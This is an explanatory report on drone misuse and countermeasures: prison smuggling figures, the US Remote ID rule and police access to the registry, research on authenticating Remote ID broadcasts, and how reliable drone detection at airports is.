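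In the same example, stopping every careless violation instead of 90% would raise the harm prevented from 32% to 35%, while stopping 30% of determined violations instead of 10% would raise it to 47%. But the second improvement may be far more expensive, or impossible with software inside the drone. Even without it, the limit could be worth having, because it would prevent about a third of the harm at almost no cost per drone.

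### Prison smuggling as a test of determined violators

Prisons are a good place to look for the determined group. The National Audit Office, which audits the British government's spending, reports in *The costs of tackling drug harms in prisons* (2026) that drugs are worth far more inside prison than outside, and that a drone can deliver a relatively large package to a precise spot. It found that drone sightings around prisons in England and Wales rose by more than 750% between 2019 and 2023.

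DJI's geofence was in force in Britain throughout that period, though it is unclear how many British prisons its map covered or how many of the drones were made by DJI. Prison staff may also have become better at reporting sightings. Even so, given the size of the increase, the geofence probably wasn't much of an obstacle to smugglers.

In January 2024, DJI replaced its British no-fly zones with warnings, and Parliament's new legal no-fly zones around prisons took effect. Flying within 400 metres of a prison became an offence in itself, with a fine of up to £2,500, as the UK government's *Anti-drone no fly zones to combat prison smuggling* explained. Until then, police could act only if they had evidence of smuggling. The law made it easier to act against someone caught with a drone controller outside a prison. It is less likely to have deterred smugglers, who already faced up to ten years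 in prison for smuggling.

HMPPS (2026), the prison and probation service for England and Wales, recorded 1,712 drone incidents in the year to March 2025, the first full year under the new law. That was 43% more than the year before. It recorded 1,497 in the year to March 2026. The American figures come from Fox News.

| Prisons | Earlier count | Later count | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | 1,712 (year to March 2025) | 1,497 (year to March 2026) | Down 13% |
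| US federal | 23 (2018) | 479 (2024) | About 21 times as many |
| South Carolina, state | 69 (2019) | 262 (2022) | Nearly 4 times as many |

None of these figures is a count of deliveries. In England and Wales, an incident counts only if a member of staff sees the drone. Several drones seen together count as one incident, and so does a drone that only takes photographs. The federal figure for 2018 is a poor baseline because the Bureau of Prisons started formal tracking that year, and the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General believed the bureau's early numbers were too low. South Carolina installed a detection system at its medium and maximum security prisons, which may account for some of its increase.

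### Nets, grilles and arrests

The fall to 1,497 came in a year of heavy spending on buildings. A minister told Parliament that the government was spending over £40 million on physical security at 34 prisons in 2025–26, or about £1.2 million each, according to Parallel Parliament's *Prisons* (2026). Much of this work involves netting and stronger windows, since a drone can deliver straight to a cell if the window is broken. Unlike a geofence, a net works against every make of drone, including home-built ones.

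It has to be intact, however. HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *Annual Report 2025-26* describes damaged netting, broken cameras and windows that were easy to breach, and says that gangs were delivering large packages by drone "with impunity". Lack of money was not always the obstacle, as the prison service left about £55 million of its security budgets unspent during the years when drone sightings were rising fastest. It spent only 75% of £100 million in 2019–22 and £67 million out of £97 million in 2022–25, according to The Independent's *New report says prisons are too slow to respond to drone smuggling*. In June 2026 ministers announced another £35 million for the prisons most at risk, according to the Ministry of Justice's *New measures to tackle prison drones, drugs and boost employment* (2026).

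HMPPS warns against crediting the trend in incidents to any single measure, and the National Audit Office has asked it to evaluate which measures work. A useful start would be to compare the 34 prisons that got the money with similar ones that didn't. The incident count for 2025–26 is still about a quarter higher than in 2023–24, when the 400-metre law came in.

Other figures suggest drugs kept arriving. Staff made 26,630 drug finds in 2025–26, 1% more than the previous year, although the number of finds depends on how much staff search. In inspection surveys, 41% of men said drugs were easy to get in their prison, compared with 39% the year before, but the inspectors visit different prisons each year. The National Audit Office notes that when one route closes, criminals look for another. If nets stop drones, some of the drugs may come in through the gate or over the wall instead.

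Police work could also explain the fall, because a few crews make a large share of the deliveries. The Metropolitan Police's *Drone gang behind majority of London prison drops jailed* describes a seven-person crew that made more than 50 drops in the three months detectives watched it. Police told the radio station LBC that the crew was responsible for 75% of all drone drops into London's prisons in that period. Officers made the first arrests in February 2025, just before the year in which incidents fell. At its old pace the crew would have made over 200 drops that year, close to the national fall of 215 incidents. The match is partly luck, since staff don't see every drop and other gangs may have taken over the crew's customers. But this one investigation could plausibly have prevented as many incidents as all the netting.

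Detectives caught that crew by watching prisons, analysing phone records and downloading flight data from drones found in or near the grounds. South Carolina officials also read the flight records of the drones they recover, and Anderson described one case in which a drone had photographed the pilot's own mailbox. The electronics that make a drone easy to fly can therefore help convict its owner, if the drone crashes or gets stuck and the records are still on it.

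American states have few other options. Fox News reports that states may detect drones and confiscate what they find, but may not jam them or shoot them down. The federal Bureau of Prisons has wider powers but little money to use them. Its director said its counter-drone programme had about $900,000 for 2026, enough for minimum coverage. The director also said the bureau had intercepted 228 attempted drops, but did not say over what period. Detection does not seem to have deterred the most organised groups. In June 2026, prosecutors charged 12 people with using six drones to make at least 38 drops into 10 federal prisons since September 2023, according to ABC News' *12 charged with allegedly using drones to smuggle contraband into prisons* (2026). The bureau already had a system that alerted staff to nearby drones.

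Some of those charged were prisoners, who allegedly scheduled the deliveries on mobile phones. Anderson thinks drone smuggling would be a smaller problem without illegal phones, which are themselves a common cargo. Bosch (2026), in *FCC Approves Cellphone Jamming in State and Local Prisons*, reported in November that the Federal Communications Commission will let state and local prisons jam phones if they first test for interference and notify nearby communities. Jamming is meant to stop prisoners from arranging deliveries, so it doesn't matter whether the drone is modified, home-built or straight from a shop.

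## Does Remote ID lead police to the operator?

When DJI dropped its geofence, it argued that police could now trace a drone through Remote ID. Tracing takes four steps, and each fails for some drones. The drone has to broadcast, a receiver has to be close enough to pick up the signal, the identifier has to match an entry in the FAA's registry, and someone with access to the registry has to respond in time to be useful.

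### What the broadcast contains

A drone with Remote ID broadcasts its identifier, position, altitude and speed over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth at least once a second, and most nearby phones can receive the signal. The reported position must be accurate to within 100 feet, according to ASSURE.

The three ways to comply give police different amounts of help. Built-in Remote ID sends the controller's position, so an officer nearby can walk to the operator without looking anything up. An add-on module sends the take-off point instead, which the operator may have left. The module also has its own serial number, and an owner can move it between drones. At the sites that the FAA sets aside for drones without Remote ID, drones may send no signal. Only schools, colleges and hobby organisations that the FAA recognises can request such a site, and the operator has to stay inside it too.

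The registry matters when the officer is too far away, when the pilot has already left, or when police want to know whether a flight has permission before sending anyone.

### Why the signal is only local

The FAA's original proposal, from December 2019, would also have required drones to report over the internet to a service provider, so police could have looked up a flight from anywhere. The FAA dropped this requirement from the final rule in January 2021 after strong public opposition, and acknowledged that it had not anticipated many of the difficulties. It argued that a broadcast is cheaper and simpler, works without an internet connection and is less exposed to a widespread failure. But a broadcast leaves no record unless a receiver is in range.

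The FAA expected companies to develop a networked version anyway. GAO's *Drones* (2024), an audit of the system, found little sign of this. A commercial drone group told the auditors that companies were generally unwilling, partly because running both versions at once could cause interference. GAO recommended that the FAA find a way to provide networked data. In May 2026 the FAA answered that a forthcoming rule on flights beyond the pilot's sight would do so, and GAO still listed the recommendation as open.

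Even the simpler version came late. Congress had asked for standards in 2016. Manufacturers had to build in Remote ID from September 2022, though the FAA held off enforcement until that December. Operators had to comply by 16 September 2023, but four days before the deadline the FAA said it would be lenient for another six months. It had not finished processing applications for exempt sites, and add-on modules were hard to buy. Since 16 March 2024, pilots without Remote ID have faced fines or suspensions, according to Flying's *FAA Remote ID Rule for Drones Takes Full Effect*. ASSURE's researchers suspected that the delay would encourage some operators to keep putting off compliance.

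### How many drones have it?

The FAA gave ASSURE these figures in April 2025, a year after full enforcement began.

| Type of registration | Total | Listing Remote ID | Share | Built in | Add-on module |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 415,095 | 207,665 | 50% | 81% | 19% |
| Recreational | 456,169 | 139,166 | 31% | 76% | 24% |

The share of registrations without Remote ID, half of commercial ones and most recreational ones, is an unreliable measure of how many drones were flying illegally. A registration lists Remote ID only if the owner has entered the serial number, so someone who bought a compliant drone and never updated the form counts as not having it. Other owners have stopped flying or fly only at exempt sites. A recreational registration also covers all of a person's drones, and only some of them may broadcast.

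Drones with Remote ID could make up a much higher share of flights than of registrations. If they fly five times as often as the rest, half of registrations would account for 83% of flights. Their share among violators is probably lower, because people who never registered don't appear in the table. To measure either share, researchers would need to compare detections from Remote ID receivers with those from sensors that don't rely on the drone's cooperation.

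The figures are more useful for deciding who should have to equip drones with Remote ID. About 246,000 commercial registrations did not list built-in Remote ID, and only 39,000 of those, or 16%, listed a module instead. The share for recreational registrations was 9%. Some of the others may have had unlisted equipment, but asking owners to buy and fit a device seems to have worked badly.

The aviation lawyer Jonathan Rupprecht found an even lower rate of apparent compliance among heavy drones. In December 2025, Rupprecht Law checked 7,459 registrations from four makers (DJI, XAG, EA Vision and Talos) in the FAA's traditional aircraft registry, which includes many crop-spraying drones. Of these, 4,630 had serial numbers that did not match the codes for drones with built-in Remote ID, and only 18 of those listed a module's number instead. The other 4,612, or 62% of the total, appeared not to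 comply.

Rupprecht chose the four makers because he deals with them most, so the sample does not represent all agricultural drones. EA Vision had filed no declaration that its drones had Remote ID, so they all failed unless the owner had listed a module. The count also did not measure whether any drone was broadcasting. Rupprecht thinks many owners trusted the manufacturer and registered the number on the airframe instead of the Remote ID number. Some of these drones might therefore broadcast correctly, but a police officer who looked up the number would find no match.

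He suggests that the FAA refuse to add a model to its list of approved aircraft until the manufacturer has declared that it has built-in Remote ID. The FAA would then check each model once instead of making thousands of checks on farmers. This would not add Remote ID to drones that farmers already own.

### The 250-gram exemption

Drones that must be registered must generally also broadcast Remote ID. The requirement applies to drones over 249 grams and to any drone flown under the commercial rules, according to the FAA's *FSLTT Law Enforcement DiSCVR API Application Process*. A 249-gram drone can therefore be exempt when its owner films a picnic but subject to the rule when the owner films a house for an estate agent.

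A receiver cannot tell whether a small drone is being flown commercially, so the lack of a broadcast from one is not evidence of an offence. Based on import records, drones below the weight limit make up roughly 30% of the American fleet, though some of their owners fly commercially and so have to broadcast.

A weight limit is easy to check with a kitchen scale, and it makes sense for collisions because a lighter drone generally does less damage. It makes less sense for deciding which drones need Remote ID, because a 249-gram drone can film a military base or interrupt a stadium game as well as a 251-gram one.

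Manufacturers also have a good reason to keep drones just under the weight limit, since their customers then avoid both registration and Remote ID. DJI's popular Mini 4 Pro is just under the limit, probably by design. As cameras and batteries improve, a fixed limit will exempt increasingly capable drones. ASSURE did detect many Mini 4 Pros broadcasting Remote ID, perhaps because their owners fly commercially or have fitted a heavier battery.

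### Receivers in range

The Remote ID rule sets no minimum range or transmitter power. ASSURE put seven receivers at five locations in Indiana and Florida and found that two-thirds of all messages came from less than a mile away, with each additional mile contributing only about 5%.

The drop in messages beyond one mile is even steeper after adjusting for area. The ring between one and two miles from a receiver covers three times the area of the one-mile circle inside it, so it would produce three times as many messages if drones were evenly spread and reception stayed equally good. It produced about a thirteenth as many, or one-fortieth of the expected number.

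Weak reception may explain only part of that gap. More people may have flown near the receivers than far from them. Some models also send up to 16 messages a second, so a few nearby drones could make up most of the count. ASSURE did not fly a test drone at known distances to separate these effects. Pierce Aerospace, which supplied the receivers, puts the usual range at about three nautical miles in cities and suburbs and seven in the countryside.

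A receiver's range affects the cost of covering a city. Ignoring overlap, a city of 300 square miles would need about 8 receivers with a range of three nautical miles, but about 95 with a range of one mile. The United States has no unified network of receivers, and ASSURE's researchers call this an obstacle to holding operators accountable.

Where a receiver is in place, its records can be useful long after the flight. For example, ASSURE's data includes the path of a drone that hit the Salesforce Tower in Indianapolis.

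### From a serial number to a name

GAO's auditors spoke to 23 police and drone organisations between 2022 and 2024. The sample was too small to represent the country, but the answers were consistent. Local, state and tribal police knew little about Remote ID and said the FAA had given them no material on how to use it. One local force thought the system could help but did not know how to use it. The FAA had concentrated on manufacturers and planned to wait until after the operators' deadline to consider what else police needed.

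Police also could not search the registry themselves. They had to send the identifier to one of the FAA's 25 law enforcement agents, who covered the whole country and also worked on matters such as drug smuggling by air. The agents typically replied within 48 hours. That may be fast enough for a prosecution, but half of recreational flights last 10 minutes or less, according to an FAA survey that ASSURE cites. All seven police agencies that GAO asked said waiting for an agent would significantly delay their response.

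One large police department had expected direct access to the FAA's drone registry once operators had to comply with Remote ID, but there were legal and organisational obstacles. Until 8 September 2023, eight days before the original compliance deadline, the FAA's privacy notice allowed it to share owners' details with police only in connection with the FAA's own enforcement. Direct access also depended on an interface that the FAA was building and an app that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was supposed to build to use it. The FAA had not started testing the interface because it had no app to connect to, and DHS had no planning documents for the app.

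### Has real-time access arrived?

Remote ID has led some agencies to the operator. In June 2025 an executive order (White House, 2025) gave the FAA 60 days to provide automated real-time access to drone owners' details, as far as privacy law allowed. By January 2026 the FAA could show GAO a working interface called DiSCVR, and DroneDJ (2026) reported its rollout that March. An officer who enters a Remote ID number can get the registered owner's name, address and phone number, and any FAA record of permission to fly in that airspace.

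Zoldi's *DiSCVR* describes how campus police used the tool of that name to investigate a suspicious drone over a university. They found the operator's number, called him at home and confirmed that he had permission for a mapping flight, without sending anyone to find him. The Transportation Security Administration, which protects airports, had run about 10,000 queries and said that checks that once took hours or days now took minutes or hours.

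But these examples come from a conference for public safety agencies, and the figure of 10,000 queries doesn't show how many led to a violator. The campus case was useful in a different way, because it saved police from chasing someone who had done nothing wrong. The FAA describes ruling out lawful drones as the tool's main benefit.

Most police still lack direct access. In June 2026 the FAA's guidance was to go through a fusion center (a regional office where agencies share intelligence) or one of the same FAA agents as before. For direct access, an officer needs a sponsor at DHS, usually a counter-drone agent of the Federal Air Marshals. In March the tool was active at 25 of 78 fusion centers, and an app for officers in the field was still only a goal. The Justice Department, including the FBI, chose not to take part and had no direct access. GAO asked DHS in January what had happened to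 DHS's own app and was still waiting for a reply in the spring.

DiSCVR does not receive Remote ID signals, so an officer still needs a receiver or the number printed on the drone. A search that finds nothing does not prove an offence, because the drone may be exempt or its permission may be missing from the database.

### Which step loses the most operators?

This example uses invented numbers to show how the losses compound. Suppose careless pilots commit 100 violations in a city. Their drones broadcast in 80% of cases, and a receiver is in range for 25% of those. The serial number leads to the right person in 80% of the remaining cases, and police get the answer soon enough to use it in half of those. Police would identify the operator in time in 100 × 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 8 cases.

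| Change | Operators identified per 100 violations |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| Every drone broadcasts (up from 80%) | 10 |
| Receivers cover 50% of flights (up from 25%) | 16 |
| Every answer comes in time (up from 50%) | 16 |
| Both of the last two | 32 |

Under these assumptions, perfect uptake would help much less than more receivers or faster answers. The conclusion would be different for a city with receivers everywhere. The example also leaves out cases where officers follow the signal straight to the pilot. This needs no lookup, but someone has to arrive before the drone lands.

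The first number is lower for determined violators. If only 5% of their flights broadcast truthfully, the original system would identify the operator in 0.5% of violations, and the best version in the table would do so in only 2%. If a smuggler's drone has no transmitter, Remote ID can't lead police to the operator, however fast the registry lookup is.

### Forged broadcasts

A determined violator can also send a false signal. Remote ID messages are designed for anyone to read, and the rule doesn't require proof of who sent them. Veara, Moy and colleagues warn in *TBRD* (2025) that an attacker could use a copied identity to make a smuggling drone look legitimate. Someone could also replay an innocent pilot's old broadcast near a stadium and send police after the wrong person. Any identifier that a machine reports about itself, including one for an AI agent, has this weakness unless someone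 else can check it.

Faster lookups make a forged identity more valuable. If police use DiSCVR to decide which drones they can ignore, a smuggler gains more by broadcasting the ID of a registered mapping company than by broadcasting no ID.

The obvious fix is a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. The technical standard for Remote ID already includes optional signatures, but observers need an internet connection to check them. Signatures also take time to compute. Veara and colleagues measured this time on a type of small processor common in add-on modules and compared it with that of their own system, TBRD.

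| Cost per message | Digital signature | TBRD |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication data | 139 bytes | 68 bytes |
| Computing time | 1.2 seconds | 10 milliseconds |
| Average power while computing | 216 milliwatts | 129 milliwatts |

A drone has to send a message every second, and the processor could not sign messages that fast. A signature also used about 200 times as much energy as TBRD, calculated as power multiplied by time. The comparison somewhat favors TBRD, because the researchers chose an unusually long signature key to match TBRD's level of security, and a shorter key would take less time and energy.

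TBRD avoids signatures by revealing its keys late. Before take-off, the pilot's phone picks a random key and runs it repeatedly through a hash function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. This gives a chain of keys in which K(i−1) = hash(K(i)). Anyone who learns K(5) can work out K(4) and every earlier key, but not K(6). The phone sends the last result, K(0), to a trusted server along with the drone's identity.

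During the flight, the drone uses the keys in order from K(1), one per second. Each message contains a code computed from the flight data and the current key, and reveals the previous second's key. A receiver can then use the revealed key to check the previous message's code. It also hashes that key back to K(0) and checks with the server that the pilot registered that value. A forger can't compute a valid code while the key is secret, and by the time the key is public, receivers no longer accept new messages that use it.

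The team tested TBRD in a simulation of four drones that used Remote ID to avoid each other. Without authentication, five fake drones made all four change course. With TBRD, the drones ignored ten fakes and flew their planned routes. A receiver still has to wait a second before it can reject a false message, a delay that matters more for avoiding a collision than for finding a pilot.

The table leaves out the larger burdens. Someone has to run the trusted server, and pilots have to register each flight with it from a secure phone. That would bring back part of the central service the FAA dropped in 2021, although the pilot would not need a constant connection. The prototype did not include the secure transfer of keys from phone to drone. As long as the rules let older drones broadcast without authentication, a forger can imitate one.

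Even perfect authentication would not show that a drone is where it says it is, because a pilot with a valid key can sign a false position. Dickerson, Guvenc and colleagues (2026), in *RSS-Based Verification of Drone Remote ID Position Claims with Unknown Transmit Power*, propose checking the position against the strength of the signal at several receivers. They model the strength in decibels as

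r = β − 10γ log₁₀(d) + noise,

where d is the distance from the drone to the receiver, β depends mainly on the transmitter's power, and γ describes how quickly the signal fades. The receivers don't know β or γ. But if the drone reports its true position, a plot of signal strength against the logarithm of distance should be close to a straight line. A false position gives the wrong distances, and the points usually stray from the line.

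In a simulation with six receivers and 20 seconds of messages, the test detected a false position 200 metres from the true one 67% of the time, with one false alarm per 1,000 tests. If police ran the test continuously, a drone reporting its true position would trigger about one false alarm every five and a half hours of flight. The results varied greatly with the drone's position. For a hovering drone, 20 seconds of messages limited how large an undetectable error could be in only 60% of the area inside the ring of receivers. Elsewhere, some false positions could be any distance from the true one and still escape any test of this kind, because different values of β and γ could explain the readings almost as well as the truth.

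If Remote ID messages stated the transmitter's power, the evidence in the worst case would be nine times as strong. That looks like an easy change to the standard, although receivers would need some way to verify the stated power. The test itself requires nothing new on the drone, but it needs several well-placed receivers around each site, and many police forces don't have even one. It also assumes that the attacker does not vary the transmitter's power.

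In *Remote ID Spoofing-Aware Trajectory Planning for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026), Webb, Bjorkman and colleagues use the signal strength measured by other drones to estimate the true position of a drone that broadcasts a false one. This reduced near-collisions in their simulation of package deliveries. Both position checks still need trials with real drones, where buildings and interference will probably make the readings noisier.

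### Privacy and the court challenge

RaceDayQuads, a Florida shop that sells racing drones, and its owner, Tyler Brennan, sued the FAA in March 2021. They argued that Remote ID amounted to "constant, warrantless governmental surveillance" and violated the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches, according to Bloomberg Law's *FAA Rule Requiring Remote ID of Drones Deemed Constitutional* (2022). They also objected to how the FAA had made the rule.

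The challengers had some reason for hope, because the same appeals court had struck down the FAA's registration rule for hobbyists in 2017. Rupprecht was one of the lawyers in both cases, as Lawfare recounts. But in July 2022 the judges unanimously rejected both arguments. Their main reason, according to AVweb's *Court Upholds Remote ID For Drones*, was that people who fly drones cannot normally have a "reasonable expectation of privacy" about where the equipment is while they are using it. In her opinion, Judge Cornelia Pillard (2022) stressed the risks of drones that can "pry, spy, crash, and drop things".

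The law review note *Brennan v. Dickson* (2023) explains that the suit challenged the rule as a whole, before it had taken full effect. A pilot could still bring a narrower case if, for example, police stored years of broadcasts and used them to reconstruct someone's movements. The lack of a national receiver network makes such tracking harder for now. A network that closed the gaps in coverage would also strengthen the privacy objection.

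The FAA protects privacy mainly by keeping names out of the broadcast. The public can see a serial number, but only the FAA and authorised agencies can look up the owner. DiSCVR users must sign an agreement on how they handle the data, which includes details of young pilots.

This gives less protection to a pilot who is worried about people nearby. An angry neighbour with a phone can use the signal to find where the pilot is standing without knowing the pilot's name. The FAA presented public access as a benefit of broadcasting. The rule also provides for replacing the serial number with temporary identifiers, which GAO described as a possible future option. These would make it harder for a stranger to recognise the same drone from day to day, but the broadcast would still reveal the pilot's position during the flight.

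## How reliable is drone detection?

Remote ID receivers find only drones that broadcast Remote ID signals. To find the rest, airports and police need sensors that don't rely on those signals. Most systems use radio receivers, radar, cameras or microphones, often in combination.

### What each sensor picks up and misses

A radio sensor detects the link between a drone and its controller and compares the signal with a library of known models. Some versions can also locate the pilot. The sensor transmits nothing, so it doesn't interfere with an airport's equipment. Radio sensors are among the cheaper kinds of detection equipment, and many sites start with them, but they can completely miss drones that give off little or no radio signal. A drone following a pre-set route may transmit very little. A drone that trails a fibre-optic cable, a thin glass thread that carries commands and video as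 light, has no radio link to detect. Both armies in Ukraine fly fibre-optic drones because jamming doesn't affect them.

Radar sends out radio waves and measures the echoes, so it can detect a drone that transmits no radio signals and measure its distance. But small drones reflect little, and echoes from the ground and buildings can hide them. Some newer radars detect the small frequency shifts that spinning propellers add to the echo. *Detection of sUAS in Urban Environments using Multi-Antenna Micro-Doppler Radar* (2026) reports a test of this approach on five types of drone. With a clear line of sight, the detection rate ranged from 60% for the smallest drone to 97% for the easiest to detect. The rate fell by only two to four percentage points for the three types also tested behind obstacles.

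Cameras let a person see the drone, but they need an unobstructed view and either light or, for infrared, a heat source. Microphones are cheap and pick up the sound of propellers, which even a drone on a cable makes. However, *EchoHawk* (2026), a study of acoustic detection, notes that microphones have a shorter range than radar and work poorly in wind and background noise. It recommends them as one layer of a larger system.

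False alarms are as much of a problem as missed drones. *Vision-Based Anti Unmanned Aerial Technology* (2025), a survey of the field, attributes the many false alarms of early radar and radio systems to weak echoes, interference and crowded radio bands. Upadhyay, Paudyal and colleagues (2026), in *Controller-Only False Confirmation in Passive RF UAV Link Detection*, found that controllers can also cause false alarms, because a controller may transmit whenever it is on, even if the drone is still in its case. They trained a detector to distinguish working drones from background signals, and it classified 79 of 80 scans correctly. But it also reported a drone in 30 of 60 scans taken with a controller on and no drone running.

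Training on controller-only scans helped, especially when the detector could decline to decide. With that option, false confirmations fell from 35% to 5%, but the detector confirmed only 40% of the real drones, down from 90%, and gave no answer for 42% of all scans. One old model, the DJI Phantom 3, caused most of the problems. The tests were indoors, with the equipment about two metres from the receivers, so the percentages don't apply to an airport. The same kind of false confirmation might still occur there. Published studies usually report accuracy against background signals, which can't reveal this error.

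### Tests that the vendors did not run

"Several companies currently claim that their detector sees 90% or 95% of drones," Geert De Cubber told Janes (2023) during a European trial of counter-drone systems. He called such claims "worthless" because no standard test existed.

One of the most informative independent tests took place at Oslo's main airport in September 2021, while the airport stayed open. INTERPOL, the international police organisation, and the Norwegian police flew drones past 17 systems and compared the flight logs with recordings of the operators' screens (INTERPOL, 2022). The table is a new count based on the results for individual systems, excluding three sets of results that repeat rows from other systems.

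| | Passive sensors, mostly radio (7 systems) | Radar (3 systems, one with a camera) | Several sensors combined (5 systems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights on which the system detected the drone | 19 of 20 | 8 of 8 | 14 of 15 |
| Flights with a position accurate to 100 metres | At most 4 of 20 | 5 of 8 | 2 of 15 |
| Typical time to detect | About 30 seconds | About 65 seconds | About 45 seconds |
| False alarms | 19 | 25 | 11 |
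| False alarms per hour of flight | 7 | 26 | 6 |

On average, the systems nearly always found the drone, but the radars raised a false alarm about every two minutes. Performance varied widely between products. Five of the seven passive systems raised no false alarms, while one combined system lost track of the drone for more than 11 seconds seven times in a seven-minute flight.

An airport buying one of these systems would probably get worse results. The vendors' staff operated the equipment, and the drones were unmodified DJI models, whose signals are in every radio sensor's library. Because of rain, the radars were tested only on the largest drone in the exercise, which weighed almost four kilograms. INTERPOL acknowledges that home-built or modified drones might have given different results. But the equipment is now five years old, and newer versions may be better.

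Vendors had nine hours to set up, and some didn't finish in time. The organisers mostly blamed the vendors' eagerness to show off their products and "a large amount of unjustified optimism". An airport that sends for equipment after the first sighting could therefore go most of a day without it.

The FAA has run a longer programme. In 2018 Congress told it to test detection and counter-drone equipment at five airports, and testing began in 2021. By June 2023, seven technologies for detecting drones and one for stopping them had passed initial tests in Atlantic City and moved on to other airports, according to GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2024). Defense Daily's *FAA Drone Detection And Mitigation Testing Shows Mixed Results* reported that 62% of the detection technologies and 33% of those for stopping drones completed the programme. Completing it doesn't mean that a system detects drones reliably,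 and the FAA was still analysing how well the technologies had worked when the article was published. The FAA and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) tested more systems in April 2026, according to Jia's *TSA Counter Drone Testing*, but the announcement gave no results.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate system can produce mostly false alarms if drones are rare. Suppose an airport's sensors record 10,000 tracks, mostly birds, vehicles and ordinary aircraft, and only 10 are unauthorised drones. If the system catches 90% of these drones and wrongly flags 0.5% of everything else, it produces 10 × 0.9 = 9 true alarms and 9,990 × 0.005 ≈ 50 false ones. Only 9 of the 59 alarms, or about 15%, are real.

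| Change to the example | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| System catches 99% of drones | 9.9 | 50 | 17% |
| System wrongly flags 0.05% of other tracks | 9 | 5 | 64% |
| 100 of the 10,000 tracks are drones | 90 | 50 | 65% |
| A second sensor has to agree | 8.1 | 5 | 62% |

Cutting the false-alarm rate makes alarms much more trustworthy, while catching more drones barely helps. The last row assumes that the second sensor confirms 90% of the true alarms and 10% of the false ones. That 10% is far higher than it would be if the two sensors' errors were unrelated, because a large bird can trigger a false alarm on both a radar and a camera.

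The same arithmetic applies to published test scores. In the urban radar study, 81% of the samples that the model labelled as drones were drones. If the model had only two labels, "drone" and "not a drone", its scores imply that about 42% of the test samples were drones and that it wrongly flagged about 15% of the rest. If one in 1,000 tracks were a drone, fewer than 1% of alarms would be real at those error rates. A working radar would do better because it could combine many samples before raising an alarm, but the 81% is a poor guide to how often its alarms would be right at an airport.

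### Reports from pilots and the public

At many airports, the first report of a drone comes from a person. GAO's 2024 audit cites TSA reports of more than 2,000 drone sightings near US airports since 2021. Pilots took evasive action 63 times in 2021 and 2022, including four times in commercial aircraft. Those pilots evidently believed they were in danger, but a balloon or a bird could have caused the same reaction.

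The FAA collects drone sighting reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, police and the public, and had received more than 6,000 since 2014 by the time of an earlier GAO audit. AVweb's *FAA Needs Better Drone-Safety Plans* reports that officials could not verify that small drones were involved in most of these sightings. Pilots have trouble identifying such small objects, and air traffic radar usually doesn't detect them, so officials often have nothing to check a report against.

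Poor record-keeping further weakened the data. The FAA's database of safety investigations did not sort entries by type of aircraft, so staff had to search for drone cases by keyword for the 2019 audit. GAO also found that the FAA had not fully analysed its data for trends. FAA inspectors said state and local police generally gave them the most useful information, but 9 of the 11 police agencies GAO interviewed said officers might not know how to respond to a drone incident or what information to give the FAA.

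People also miss drones that are there. After police installed a detector at Oslo's airport in 2021, the number of drones it found in the controlled airspace surprised everyone, an INTERPOL specialist said in Unmanned Airspace's *Interpol tests counter drone systems at Oslo Airport*. Sighting reports can therefore overstate the number of drones in one place and understate it in another, so no single correction would fix both errors.

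### Gatwick and New Jersey

Gatwick closed in December 2018 largely because of eyewitness reports of a drone. The closure led to cancelled flights, disrupted the journeys of about 140,000 passengers and cost up to €64 million. Sussex Police considered most of the witnesses credible, and many of them worked at the airport. But officers arrested a local couple who turned out not to be involved, and closed the investigation in September 2019 without identifying a culprit. No verified photograph of the drone has emerged.

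The chief constable also said that some of the reports might have been of the police's own drones, which were searching for the intruder. A search can therefore produce new sightings that keep the runway closed. The Gatwick incident is best classed as unconfirmed. A drone may well have been there at the start, but the number of reports is poor evidence of how long it stayed.

In New Jersey, most reports of drones came from the public. Of the more than 5,000 reports received by mid-December 2024, only about 100, or 2%, had produced leads worth investigating. Federal agencies attributed the sightings to a mixture of lawful drones, aeroplanes, helicopters and stars.

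The FAA tested detection systems in New Jersey the following year. It told TWZ that the tests were unrelated to the sightings (*FAA Testing Drone Detection Systems In New Jersey*), though the transportation secretary implied they were a direct result.

### The European airport closures

On 22 September 2025, Copenhagen and Oslo airports closed for hours after reports of drones, stranding tens of thousands of passengers. The next day, Danish police attributed the Copenhagen incident to "a capable operator" (TimesLIVE, *Drones that shut Copenhagen Airport flown by ‘capable operator’, Danish police say*, 2025). Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen called it "the most serious attack" on Denmark's critical infrastructure (Burke and Silk, *Denmark PM*, 2025). Denmark then temporarily banned all civilian drone flights, Germany sent a frigate, and France sent 35 personnel with counter-drone equipment.

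Nine months later, police closed the Copenhagen investigation without a suspect. They could neither confirm nor rule out that there had been drones around the airport, according to *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown* (Jeppesen and Rasmussen, 2026). A week earlier, Denmark's armed forces had concluded from soldiers' reports and technical information that drones had flown over military installations several times that September. The two findings don't conflict, since they concern different places, but the military's finding doesn't prove that there were drones over the airport.

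Mick West, who investigates claims about unidentified objects, thinks people often mistake stars, satellites and distant planes for drones. DroneXL's *Denmark quietly debunks drone sightings* (2025) uses his analysis to call the threat a "phantom", which is a stronger claim than the police made.

Luxembourg had a similar case a year later, when its airport closed temporarily during a series of alerts between 18 and 21 September 2026 and 19 flights had to divert, according to Paperjam's *Le gouvernement ne peut pas confirmer la présence de drones au Findel*. At the end of the month, Prime Minister Luc Frieden said that the drones were one to two metres across and were not shop-bought. In November he told members of parliament that the government could not confirm they were drones. Marques (2026), in *Alerte aux drones*, reports that Luxembourg's experts, with help from foreign agencies, found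 no radio frequencies that they could attribute to drones.

In both countries, officials described the operator or the aircraft in detail before anyone had established that there was a drone. The lack of proof afterwards is also hard to interpret. Denmark's justice minister said that in hybrid warfare (hostile acts short of open war) "the adversary does not reveal itself". That may be true, but a government could use the same reasoning to treat almost any unexplained light as a possible attack.

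### Closing the runway or ignoring the alarm

Gatwick's losses were as much as €1.9 million an hour, so a half-hour closure at that rate would cost about €1 million. If an airport closed for half an hour after each of the 59 alarms in the earlier example, it would lose about €57 million, and only 9 of those closures would be for a real drone. Short closures probably cost less per hour, because aircraft can circle or wait at the gate. But even one sighting can be expensive. After one, Cologne Bonn Airport suspended flights for about two and a half hours and diverted 15 passenger flights, according to Airways' *Drone Sighting Halts Flights at Cologne Bonn Airport*.

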